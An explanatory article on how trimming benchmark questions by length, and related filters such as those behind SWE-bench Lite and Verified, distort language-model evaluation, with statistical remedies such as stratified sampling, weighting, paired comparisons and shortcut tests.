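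*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth (2026)* added question length to a statistical model that ranks 45 language models, and none of the 45 moved by more than one place. This is limited evidence about trimming, because every question stayed in the data and the added term accounted for how question length affects judges' ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

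Trimming should usually leave rankings unchanged if length affects every model about equally, as Cabrera and colleagues found for mathematics problems. Rankings are more likely to change when a benchmark compares systems that work in different ways.

### Short and long search queries

*Overview of the TREC 2021 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) covers search systems that worked in different ways. NIST organises TREC, a series of evaluations in which research groups submit results from their own search systems. In 2021, the track's organisers sampled equal numbers of queries with fewer than ten words and with ten or more, partly to find out whether length changes which systems do best.

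Participants searched for whole documents in one task and for short passages in the other. Because of budget limits, assessors judged the results for only 57 queries in the document task (28 short and 29 long) and 53 in the passage task (25 short and 28 long). The main score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts the most relevant results near the top of its first ten.

Craswell and colleagues ranked the systems separately on short and long queries, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when the two numbers are equal. Craswell and colleagues describe the agreement as relatively low.

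Traditional systems, which mostly match words, did worse on long queries. The table shows the scores of the best one in each task.

| Task | Short queries | Long queries |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Passages | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Query length had little effect on the neural systems, which use pretrained language models, but the best traditional system scored higher on short queries than on long ones. A length limit would therefore have changed the neural systems' apparent lead. On all the document queries, the best neural system scored 0.74 and the best traditional one 0.65. If the neural system did equally well at both lengths, its lead of about 0.10 would fall to 0.05 with only short queries and rise to 0.13 with only long ones.

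These results are uncertain because the samples are small. Two rankings based on fewer than 30 queries each would disagree somewhat even if length had no effect, so the low agreement would be more informative if compared with the agreement between rankings from two random halves of the queries. If scores on individual document queries have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is plausible for this measure, the drop from 0.69 to 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.07, so on its own it could be due to chance.

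Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop because the neural systems did not share it. If the sample had happened to contain some unusually hard long queries, the neural systems should have done worse on them too. The drop also appeared in both tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the organisers drew the queries for both from the same set.

Rankings from long queries alone agreed more closely with the overall ranking than rankings from short queries alone did. Craswell and colleagues suggest that long queries may distinguish systems better. They also point out that the sets contained slightly more long queries, which gives those queries more influence on the overall ranking. Assessors found an average of 147 relevant documents for long queries and 141 for short ones.

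Sampling equal numbers of short and long queries makes the two easy to compare, but long queries are less common in ordinary search traffic. An overall score meant to describe that traffic would need to give short queries more weight.

### Why length can seem not to matter after trimming

Trimming also makes it harder to study the effect of length, because the remaining items have similar lengths. Statisticians call this range restriction. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, gives the example of a study of age and athletic performance that includes only college students of the usual age. The study would find little connection between the two, even though toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than college students.

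In a benchmark, the size of the effect depends on how much trimming narrows the spread of lengths. Let *r* be the correlation between length and failure in the full pool, and let *u* be the standard deviation of length after trimming divided by the standard deviation before. If failure has a variance of 1 in the full pool, length accounts for *r*² of it and everything else for 1 − *r*². Trimming reduces the part due to length to *r*²*u*² and leaves the rest alone. The new correlation is the square root of length's share of the new total:

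*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

This is the standard formula for direct selection, which Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006) discuss in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*.

The correlation that Cabrera and colleagues found between problem length and failure was 0.28. With *u* = 0.6, the formula gives

*r*′ = 0.28 × 0.6 / √(1 − 0.078 + 0.028) ≈ 0.17

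Suppose question lengths follow a bell curve and a builder removes the shortest eighth and the longest eighth of the items. The standard deviation of length falls to about 0.6 of its original value (this ratio is *u*), and length would then account for about 3% of the variation in failure instead of 8%.

A change of this size can determine whether a study finds an effect. With 100 items, a correlation of 0.28 is nearly three standard errors from zero. With the 75 items left after trimming, the correlation of 0.17 is about 1.5 standard errors from zero. A researcher who had only the trimmed benchmark might well report that length made no significant difference, and a builder might then cite that result as evidence that trimming was harmless.

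The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The relationship is a straight line, with the same scatter at every length.** Model A in the two-model example violates this assumption. It does worst on short items and second worst on long ones, so the two ends nearly cancel out. If short, medium and long items count as −1, 0 and 1, the correlation between length and accuracy is only 0.05, even though accuracy is 10 to 20 points lower in the tails.
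- **The builder selected items by length alone.** Filters that use quality ratings or difficulty may also narrow the range of lengths, but the formula doesn't describe their effect. Hunter and colleagues show that applying the direct-selection correction to indirect selection leaves correlations too low. They estimate that this mistake led earlier reviews to understate the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%.
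- **The correlation is a Pearson correlation, which uses the lengths themselves.** The figure of 0.28 is a Spearman rank correlation, so 0.17 is an illustration of the likely size of the effect and not a prediction for those problems.

Selecting on several qualities at once can distort the correlation even more. In Small's simulations of university admissions, some selection rules made a useful test score look unrelated to later performance, or negatively related to it. Students with low scores got in only if they had some other strength, which helped them do well. The same could happen if a benchmark builder kept long questions only when reviewers found them exceptionally clear. The remaining long questions might be no harder than the short ones, even if long questions in the full pool were much harder.

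Range restriction weakens the correlation but, under the same assumptions, does not change the slope. If the failure rate rises by 8 points each time length doubles in the full pool, it should rise by about 8 points per doubling in the trimmed one. The slope's standard error is nearly twice as large when *u* is 0.6 and a quarter of the items have been removed. A researcher with only a trimmed benchmark should therefore report the slope and its uncertainty, since a weak correlation may only mean that the remaining questions are similar in length.

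## What trimming does to claims about real-world difficulty

A length filter that removes few questions from a benchmark can still exclude most of what people ask for in practice. Whether a score on the remaining questions reflects performance in real use depends on how common the excluded kinds of questions are in real use, and nobody can learn that from the benchmark alone.

### When a trimmed score still describes real use

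The formula for how trimming changes a benchmark's own score also works for claims about real use. Suppose a share *v* of real requests falls outside a filter's limits, and a model succeeds on a share *K* of the requests inside the limits and a share *R* of those outside. If the benchmark's items are otherwise typical of real requests, its score overstates real performance by

*v*(*K* − *R*)

The only difference is that *v* is a share of real requests instead of a share of the pool, and those shares can be very different. Suppose a filter removes 3% of the pool but would exclude 40% of real requests, and a model gets 80% right within the length limits and 65% outside them. Trimming then raises the benchmark score by less than half a point, but the trimmed score overstates real performance by 6 points.

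A trimmed benchmark supports a claim about real use if any one of these conditions holds:

- Requests like the removed ones are rare in that use, so *v* is close to zero.
- Models do about equally well on them, so *K* and *R* are close. Someone has to check this by testing models outside the limits.
- The claim covers only the range that the filter kept, such as "82% on contract questions with up to 2,000 words of context".

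Narrowing the claim helps only if people can tell whether a new request is inside the range before they rely on the model. They can easily check a word count, but some filters depend on facts that nobody knows until the work is done.

### How long real requests are

Request lengths differ so much between uses that the same limit can be harmless in one and exclude most requests in another. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (Porat and Yom-Tov, 2026) cites an analysis of about 15 million queries to MSN, Microsoft's search engine before Bing. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) covers conversations with chatbots, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) covers a company's customer-service agent. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) covers requests to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code on their own. *State of AI* (Aubakirova,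 Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models.

| Use | What the figure counts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | One query | Mean 2.4 words |
| Chatbots | One user message | Median 13 tokens |
| Customer service | The customer's text | Median 19 words |
| Coding agents | The first request in a session | Mean 1,427 characters |
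| All uses of OpenRouter | Everything sent to the model | Mean over 6,000 tokens |

In the MSN log, 99.9% of queries had fewer than 12 words. Excluding queries of 12 words or more from a search benchmark could therefore change the estimated score on that traffic by at most 0.1 percentage points. The same limit would exclude more than half of the customer-service texts. But the MSN log is old, and queries were already getting longer when researchers analysed it.

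Half of the messages in *ThoughtTrace* have 13 tokens or fewer. People often describe chat prompts as hundreds of tokens long, which is true of some averages because a few users paste in whole documents. Coding requests can be short too. In *Codified Context* (2026), which follows a single software project, over 80% of 2,801 human prompts had 100 words or fewer.

The OpenRouter figure is much larger because it includes earlier messages, files and instructions that software adds to the user's words. The average OpenRouter request was about 1,500 tokens in early 2024. Most of the growth since then came from programming, where requests now routinely exceed 20,000 tokens. A 3,000-token limit on everything the model receives would therefore exclude the average OpenRouter request, while the same limit on only what the user types would exclude very few chat messages.

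Even identifying what a user typed takes work. Kim and colleagues started with 1,589 first requests from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. They discarded 871, mostly because a language model or another tool had written the text. The remaining 718 averaged 1,427 characters.

### MS MARCO and the length of the answer

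According to Craswell and colleagues, MS MARCO's million queries came from real Bing traffic. The dataset's builders dropped offensive and non-English queries, then kept only the 10–20% of English queries that a program judged answerable with a short passage. They wanted to exclude searches for a particular website ("youtube"), searches that needed a long answer ("beef wellington recipe") and searches by people who wanted to buy something ("buy xbox live").

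A filter on answers can also change which questions remain. MS MARCO's queries average 6.1 tokens in the data Sugawara and colleagues used, more than twice the MSN average. Part of that difference may come from MS MARCO's later date, but the filter also removed searches for a website or a product, which tend to be very short.

The queries missing from MS MARCO make up 80–90% of English searches, and systems are unlikely to perform equally well on them and on the queries it includes. Finding YouTube's home page is trivial for most search systems, while finding a good recipe takes a different kind of judgment from finding a sentence that states a fact. A score on MS MARCO is therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles web search as a whole.

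The narrowed claim is much easier to support, because a high score is good evidence that a system can find short answers to questions that have them. Since the filter uses only the query, a search company could apply a similar one to its own traffic and work out how many searches the claim covers.

About 35% of the queries that passed the filter had no answer in the ten passages that the annotators read. The builders kept these queries and made predicting whether a query was answerable part of the task.

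### WildBench and ordinary chats

WildBench comes closer to the use it is meant to represent. After filtering by length, number of turns and rated difficulty, Lin and colleagues sampled 1,500 tasks so that the mix of categories, such as coding and creative writing, resembled the mix in WildChat. Human reviewers then cut these to 1,024. AlpacaEval, which draws on older datasets instead of real chats, consists mostly of requests for information and includes more than 20 requests for recipes. Over 57% of the tasks in ArenaHard, another benchmark of real queries, are about coding.

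The average WildBench query has 979 characters, compared with 406 in ArenaHard and 165 in AlpacaEval. A benchmark with length limits can be more realistic than one without them, because realism depends more on where the questions come from than on whether they were filtered by length.

Longer queries aren't necessarily more realistic. At roughly four characters per token, the average WildBench query has about 245 tokens and the average AlpacaEval query about 41. AlpacaEval's average is much closer to the 13-token median in *ThoughtTrace*, although an average and a median aren't directly comparable. WildBench's queries are long partly because its filters removed the shortest ones, and probably also because easy requests tend to be short.

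Matching WildChat's mix of categories doesn't ensure that WildBench matches its difficulty. If half of the coding requests in WildChat were easy one-line questions, WildBench could contain the right share of coding requests and still draw all of them from the hard half.

The messages excluded by the ten-token minimum are probably not rare, because the minimum is close to the median message length. Models may do well on many of them, such as simple factual questions, but others may be harder because the user left out something important. The 3,000-token maximum matters less for typed chat messages.

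The limit on conversation length is harder to defend. Lin and colleagues excluded conversations of more than five turns because long ones tend to wander between topics. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of only two exchanges per conversation in WildChat, but a median of three and a mean of 11.2 for conversations with Google's Gemini in ShareChat, a newer collection. Conversations of up to five exchanges can contribute at most 5 to that mean, so a five-turn limit would keep most of the Gemini conversations but exclude over half of their exchanges.

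Because WildBench leaves out easy tasks, its scores probably understate how well models do in ordinary chats. Lin and colleagues wanted tasks that would separate strong models from weaker ones, and they have good evidence that WildBench does so. For top models, one of its two scores correlates at 0.98 with ratings on hard tasks from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. This evidence supports claims about which model is better at demanding requests, but not about how often a model satisfies its users.

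### SWE-bench Lite: rules on the question and the solution

Each task in SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real Python project and an issue (a bug report or feature request) that someone posted about it. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check the result. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of the original 2,294 tasks, so it costs less to run. The SWE-bench website lists the rules its builders used to choose those 300.

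| Applies to | Lite removes a task if | Work this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The description has fewer than 40 words | Terse reports |
| Question | The description has images, external links, or references to code changes or other issues | Reports that rely on a screenshot or an earlier discussion |
| Solution | The reference fix edits more than one file | Changes that affect several parts of a program |
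| Solution | The reference fix has more than three edit hunks, or separate blocks of changed lines | Scattered changes within one file |
| Solution | The reference fix creates or removes a file | New components and reorganisation |
| Grading | The tests check error messages | Tasks where a sound fix can fail over its wording |

The builders then sampled 300 tasks from those that passed, so part of the reduction was random and shouldn't bias the score.

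The rules on the question can remove a terse report that needs only a one-line fix, while the rules on the solution can remove a careful 500-word report because it needs changes in six files. The solution rules probably exclude more issues. *AIOS* (2024) gives the average SWE-bench issue as 195 words, far above the 40-word minimum, but the average fix touches 1.7 files, above the one-file maximum.

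The one-file rule also tends to exclude tasks that add new features. Among 381 tasks that Kim and colleagues took from two later benchmarks in the SWE-bench family, the median bug fix changed two files and the median new feature changed four. A model could therefore do well on Lite without adding a substantial feature.

SWE-bench Lite was meant to preserve the full benchmark's range of difficulty, but OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that Lite is easier. Experienced developers estimated that about 22% of SWE-bench tasks would take over an hour, compared with fewer than 10% in Lite. In August 2024 the best systems scored 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite. When OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty, scores on the two were about the same, so Lite's higher scores seem to come from its larger share of easy tasks.

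Larger changes aren't rare, and models do worse on them, so Lite fails the first two conditions as a measure of software work in general. Narrowing the claim doesn't help much, because Lite selects bugs partly by their solutions. A developer with a new bug report can count its words, but often can't know how many files the fix will change until someone has found it. "This agent fixes 43% of bugs that need changes in only one file" is valid but hard to use when deciding which bugs to give the agent.

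Lite is better suited to comparing systems than to estimating how much work any of them can do. It left their order almost unchanged in Li's comparison, but a correct ranking doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

The 40-word rule is also a poor test of clarity. OpenAI's example of a good task has a description of about 28 words. It names a function that crashes, shows the input that crashes it and quotes the error. OpenAI's example of a bad task has a 36-word description. It reports that a program ignores one of its settings, but the hidden test requires a warning with exact wording that the description doesn't mention. Lite's rule would remove both tasks. The bad one would still be nearly impossible even if its description had 100 more words about the setting.

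### SWE-bench Verified: people judge the clarity

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team filtered tasks more directly for SWE-bench Verified. They had 93 professional developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers judging whether each task's description was specific enough and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any of its reviewers found a serious problem.

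Reviewers flagged the descriptions of 38.3% of tasks and the tests for 61.1%, and the review removed 68.3% of tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that this was probably too strict. With the best available setup, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 tasks in Verified. Unlike with Lite, scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review removed impossible tasks at every level.

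The review also removed most of the long tasks, although nobody had set a length limit. About 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or roughly 377, would take a developer over an hour. OpenAI included as many of these as it could, but Verified has only 45. That is about 12% of the long tasks, whereas Verified includes 32% of all tasks. Fair tests may be harder to write for large changes, but whatever the reason, Verified is also weak evidence about long tasks.

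In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models didn't solve consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Models had also seen some of the tasks in training, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some task descriptions or fixes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

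Filtering by word count wouldn't have caught these faults. One faulty task has a clear description, well over 40 words long, of a mathematical function that misses one of the solutions to an equation. Its hidden tests also check fixes for two bugs that the description leaves out. Models often fixed the described bug but still failed.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark called SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of Pro's tasks are also broken.

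Human review is a better way to find unclear tasks than counting words, even if reviewers miss a lot, but it doesn't make the remaining tasks typical of real work. Epoch AI describes Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects. Among the requests Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common specific purpose was understanding existing code (18.2%), ahead of debugging (12.1%).

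### When the real request is vague

A good reason to leave out vague requests is that some have no gradable answer. If a user asks an agent to make a page "look nicer", many different changes might be acceptable, and a test written for one of them would reject the rest. Every model would then fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. This construct-irrelevant variance would make the benchmark worse, however common such requests are.

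But Kim and colleagues found that 88% of real coding requests are vague, stating only the problem, or the problem plus incidental details such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro are that vague. To measure the effect, they rewrote the descriptions of their 381 tasks in the style of real requests, with only that much information, and kept the same hidden tests. All seven models they tried scored lower, by 4.0 to 8.0 points and by 6.4 on average. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second.

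None of the 381 original descriptions was that sparse, so the overstatement formula applies directly. With *v* = 0.88 and *K* − *R* = 6.4 points, scores on the full descriptions would overstate performance in real use by about 5.6 points, if the tasks were otherwise typical.

The length of a bug report explains little of its difficulty. Kim and colleagues took reports that contained every kind of information and removed one kind at a time, testing four of the models. Removing the incidental details, the description of the user's system and the steps to reproduce the bug made the reports much shorter but lowered success by only 1.8 points on average. Also removing the statement of what the program should do lowered it by another 8.0 points. Only 5.4% of real bug requests include such a statement, compared with 73.5% of those in the benchmarks. A minimum word count can keep a long report that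 lacks this statement and drop a short one that includes it.

Some of those 8 points may not reflect ability. The hidden tests stayed the same, so they may sometimes have required behaviour that the shortened request no longer mentioned and that no developer could have guessed. The seven models also didn't include the strongest ones available, which might be better at working out what a user wants.

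Working out what a user wants is part of a coding agent's job. The later OpenAI audit distinguishes underspecified requests from those that an agent can resolve by studying the surrounding code. A benchmark is fairer without the first kind, but excluding the second removes cases that a good engineer would handle and a poor one wouldn't.

An agent can also ask for clarification, but Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code, the agent in most of their sessions, stopped to do so in only about 3% of turns. Users corrected it or otherwise pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. Not all of that pushback comes from vague requests, and the developers in the collection are early adopters who may be unusually demanding. But a benchmark in which every request is clear and the agent gets only one message can't test whether an agent asks when it should.

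Vague requests are easier to grade when the benchmark includes the rest of the conversation. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a language model plays a user who makes an incomplete request, then inspects the agent's work and gradually reveals the other requirements, over about seven messages per task. The requirements eventually become specific enough to test. In most of its attempts, a model called Kimi submitted its work after the user's first correction, before receiving the remaining requirements, a failure that a benchmark with full instructions at the start would not detect.

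Simulated users may not write like real ones. In *Screen Before You Serve*, simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words, compared with 19 for real customers. The simulation also capped conversations at eight customer messages, while about one in twenty real conversations reached ten or more. A benchmark built with simulated users can therefore miss both the shortest requests and the longest conversations, even without a length filter.

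## Ways to deal with length without discarding the tails

A benchmark builder who distrusts very short or very long questions can often find out what is wrong with them, or measure how they affect scores, and still keep most of them. This takes more work than filtering by word count, and the right method depends on the suspected problem. For example, reading a sample of long questions can reveal broken ones, but it won't show how often models use a shortcut to answer them.

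### Read a sample and repair the faults

Suppose 400 questions in a pool exceed a proposed limit. The builder reads 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 9 are faulty. That is 15%, with a standard error of

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 60) ≈ 0.046

or about 5 points. Removing all 400 would probably discard about 340 sound questions to get rid of 60 bad ones. If all 60 are sound, the share of faulty questions in the tail is probably below 5%, because at 5% a run of 60 sound ones would occur less than one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

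A sample doesn't locate the faulty questions outside it. To find them, the builder has to read the whole tail or, if the faults have a common cause, write a check for that cause.

Some faulty questions need only a small repair. Meiklejohn and colleagues took their questions from Reddit, where "How can I get my account back?" is clear in a forum about the chat service Discord. Nobody could answer it outside the forum, so they changed it to "How can I get my Discord account back?" A ten-token minimum would remove the question even after the repair, since it has only nine tokens. The added word restores something that the original readers knew. Adding details that the writer never gave anyone would be harder to defend, because it would make a vague request clear, and a model may well face vague requests in practice.

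*EgoTools* has a "fix-first" policy for its 1,000 questions. Software checks each question for 22 kinds of defect. The builders delete only empty submissions and exact duplicates. A language model fixes repairable faults with the smallest edit that works, and people review any question whose meaning or answer is uncertain. Annotators who hadn't written the questions then examined a sample of 250 and flagged 14 as ambiguous or having several plausible answers. The builders reviewed those 14, but if the sample was typical, the other 750 contained about 40 more such questions.

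Leaving the repairs to a language model is risky, so a person should still check each rewrite. In *BenchMarker*, three models tried to correct the writing errors in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the questions gained a new error. An error here means a violation of one of 19 strict exam-writing rules, as judged by language models, so the figures probably overstate how many questions are really broken.

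Removing only faulty questions can still narrow a benchmark. In HellaSwag, models choose the most sensible ending for a short passage taken from a video description or how-to article. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found so many faulty questions in it that removing them would eliminate most of the video descriptions, which make up about a third of the benchmark. Removing faulty questions can also change rankings. When *BenchMarker* dropped every question with two or more writing errors from 12 benchmarks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second place to fourth among ten models, a bigger change than random removal produced.

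### Sample from every range of lengths

A benchmark builder can divide the question pool into length strata, each covering one range of lengths, and draw a set number of questions from each instead of cutting off the shortest and longest. The organisers of TREC 2021 did this with short and long search queries.

Meiklejohn and colleagues divided questions into three strata by length: under 333 characters, 333 to 665, and 666 to 999. They required at least 10 questions per stratum in each of their nine topics, so each stratum has at least 90 of the 450 questions. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, and a model got 80% right, the standard error of its score would be about 4 percentage points with 90 questions and about 13 with 10. The minimum is therefore large enough to compare lengths across the whole benchmark, but not within a single topic.

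Their main table gives scores by topic, by the type of help the user wanted and by whether the user had already tried something, but not by length, so readers can't tell from it whether the models did worse on longer questions. A benchmark builder who samples by length should publish the score for each length stratum.

Stratified sampling needs enough good questions in every stratum. If the pool has only seven good long questions on a topic, the builder may be tempted to accept three poor ones to reach a minimum of ten. It would be better to write or collect three more good ones.

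### Weight the scores to match a real use

A benchmark with equal numbers of short, medium and long questions won't match most real uses. The builder can correct for this afterwards by weighting each stratum's score by its share of real requests. If *W*ₕ is the share of requests in stratum *h*, and a model gets a share *p*ₕ of that stratum's *n*ₕ questions right, the weighted mean is

*W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + *W*₃*p*₃ + …

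and its standard error is

√(*W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ + *W*₃²*p*₃(1 − *p*₃)/*n*₃ + …)

Here is an invented example, with one benchmark, one model and two organisations that might use the model.

| Stratum | Questions | Accuracy | Share of a help desk's requests | Share of a law firm's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Medium | 100 | 90% | 30% | 30% |
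| Long | 100 | 60% | 10% | 60% |

The ordinary average is 76.7%. For the help desk, the weighted mean is

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.81

with a standard error of

√(0.36 × 0.16/100 + 0.09 × 0.09/100 + 0.01 × 0.24/100) ≈ 0.026

For the law firm, the same results give 71%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. This figure is less certain because it depends mostly on the long questions, where accuracy is closest to 50% and so varies most from sample to sample. Both standard errors assume that the organisations know their shares exactly. Estimating the shares from a small or outdated log of requests would add error that the formula leaves out.

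The weighted mean is standard in survey statistics. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses it when people can grade only some of a model's answers. The paper groups the answers by an automatic score, has people grade a sample from each group, and can then adjust each group's average if the sampled answers had unusually high or low automatic scores. A benchmark builder could make a similar adjustment for length if the benchmark's long questions were shorter, on average, than the long requests in real use.

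A builder who knows the weights in advance can also choose how many questions to put in each stratum. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, recommends assigning more questions to strata that have more weight and more varied results. For the help desk, the most precise split of 300 questions would be about 190 short, 71 medium and 39 long. This lowers the standard error of the weighted mean from 2.6 points to 2.2, but leaves the score for long questions with a standard error of nearly 8 points. Equal numbers are safer if several organisations with different needs will use the benchmark. The best split also depends on a guess at the accuracy in each stratum, which *CleanScore* says should come from a pilot, not the final results.

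Weighting tends to change scores more than rankings. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted the subjects in MMLU in three ways: equally, by their number of questions, and with double weight for science and mathematics. The scores changed with each weighting, but the ranking stayed the same, and the top model led the next by between 9.8 and 10.7 points. Most changes of weight would not reverse a lead that large. But in the invented example, a second model could easily beat the first for the law firm and lose to it for the help desk.

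No weight can recover a stratum that has no questions. If the builder had trimmed the long questions, the help desk would know only that its true figure was

0.48 + 0.27 + 0.1*R*

where *R* is the model's unknown accuracy on long questions. That could be anything from 75% to 85%. For the law firm, the range would run from 35% to 95%, which is useless. An analyst might be tempted to drop the missing stratum and scale up the other weights until they add to 1. This gives 83.3% for the help desk and 87.5% for the law firm, because it amounts to assuming that the model does as well on long questions as on the others. The law firm's figure would be 16.5 points too high.

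Weighting also assumes that the questions left in each stratum resemble the missing ones. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) had this problem when it rewrote benchmark questions in different styles. Some questions never produced an acceptable rewrite, and those that did may have been easier on average than the full set. The paper therefore grouped the original questions by how well models did on them, and gave each group its original share of the benchmark. A builder could correct a trimmed benchmark for difficulty in the same way after running the models on the full pool. But even if a 300-word question and a 3,000-word question are equally hard overall, different models may get them wrong.

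### Compare short and long versions of one question

Stratified scores show whether a model does worse on long questions, but not why. To find out why, a benchmark builder can test the model on a short and a long version of the same question. E-GSM did this by expanding school mathematics problems into longer stories. Shortening real questions is often easier than lengthening them. For example, a question about a forty-page lease could have a second version with only the clauses that bear on the answer. A model that gets only the short version right probably has trouble reading the full lease, while one that gets both wrong may not know the law.

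Pairs also make better use of a limited number of questions. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both versions. It gets 24 right only in the short version and 10 right only in the long one, so its accuracy is 14/200, or 7 points, higher on the short versions. If *s* is 24, *l* is 10 and *n* is 200, the standard error of that difference is

√(*s* + *l* − (*s* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n* ≈ 0.029

The 7-point difference is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the scores of 80% and 73% came from two unrelated sets of 200 questions, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and chance could easily explain the difference.

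Comparing long and short versions of a question depends on both having the same answer, and someone has to check that they do. A long version can lose a fact from the original, and a short version can omit an exception that changes the answer. The comparison also estimates the effect of length only on these particular questions. It doesn't show how well the model handles real long requests, which may be longer because they ask for more.

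### Include length in the analysis

Strata put a 335-character question and a 660-character question in the same group, and need fairly large groups to give a precise score. A regression can use the exact length of every question. One version is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bL* + *cL*² + *u*

Here *p* is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, and *L* is the logarithm of the question's length, measured in standard deviations from the average. The term *u* allows for each question being harder or easier than expected for its length. This is a generalized linear mixed model. NIST compares such models with simple averages, and uses them to estimate how hard each question is and how much different sources contribute to the variation in scores.

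The squared term is there because a model may do worse on both the shortest and the longest questions. If *a* is 1.39, *b* is 0 and *c* is −0.2, the model gets 80% of typical questions right at the average length and 64% at two standard deviations above or below it. A regression with only a linear term, like the one Cabrera and colleagues fitted to mathematics problems, would show no effect of length here.

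A regression can't make up for removing the tails either. If the builder in this example removed every question more than one standard deviation from the average length, accuracy on the rest would range only from 77% to 80%. A straight line fitted to those results would predict about 79% at every length, which is 15 points too high for questions two standard deviations from the average. A curve might do better, but its predictions outside the limits would depend entirely on it having the right shape.

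The regression can also easily omit an important variable. If most of the long questions come from one source, and its questions are hard for other reasons, the regression will attribute that difficulty to length unless it includes the source as a variable.

### Test for shortcuts directly

A benchmark builder who suspects that models can use shortcuts to answer long or short questions can run a partial-input baseline, such as a model that sees only the answer options, on each length group. If the baseline does no better on the tails than on the middle, removing the tails won't fix the problem.

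Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening passage from HellaSwag's questions and found that about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. All ten models they tested could answer 18% of the questions without the passage.

A far cruder program can do well on TruthfulQA. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a version with 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Their program never sees the question and knows only six things about an answer:

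- whether it opens with a negation such as "no"
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- what share of its words are different from one another

They fitted a logistic regression, which combines the six features into a probability that the answer is true, on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. The regression classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

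Length contributes little to the program's accuracy. The program still gets 68.4% right without the word count, but only 62.5% without the number of negations. The word "no" appears in 195 of the true answers and 49 of the false ones, probably because the questions are about things people wrongly believe.

In HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions with accurate and made-up answers, length is the main clue to whether an answer is accurate. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues report the result as an AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The six features have an AUC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA and 0.973 on HaluEval QA. A limit on question length wouldn't help with HaluEval QA, because the clue is the difference in length between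 the answers.

*BenchMarker* found a much smaller problem in TruthfulQA. Models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% remained after *BenchMarker* excluded cases in which the models had inferred the question. This is compatible with the six-feature result. A model given the options "Nothing happens" and "You will have seven years of bad luck" can infer that the question is about breaking a mirror, and may still choose the first because it starts with "Nothing". The six-feature program can't infer any question, so its success proves that the clue exists. Neither experiment shows how much models rely on the clue when they are given the question.

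An options-only test can also miss shortcuts that depend on the wording of the question. In the earlier question about why a plant's leaves turn pale, for example, the correct option repeats two words from the question. A builder has to test for word matching separately, with the question included.

### Prune the pairs that strengthen a clue

Removing every answer that contains "no" would be a clumsy way to fix TruthfulQA. A clue is useless once it points to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one, so a builder can keep many of the questions that contain it. Namjoo and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Audit-Prune that looks for a large set of questions with this balance:

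1. Fit the six-feature program to all the pairs of answers. This gives each feature *f* a weight *β*_f, which is larger if the program relies on it more.
2. For each feature, work out whether true answers tend to have more of it or less of it than false answers.
3. For each pair, work out the gap *g*_f between the true and false answers on each feature, in standard deviations. Add up |*β*_f| × |*g*_f| over the features whose gap points in the usual direction, and ignore the others.
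4. Remove the pair with the highest total, then refit the program and recalculate everything.
5. Repeat until the AUC is 0.53 or lower.
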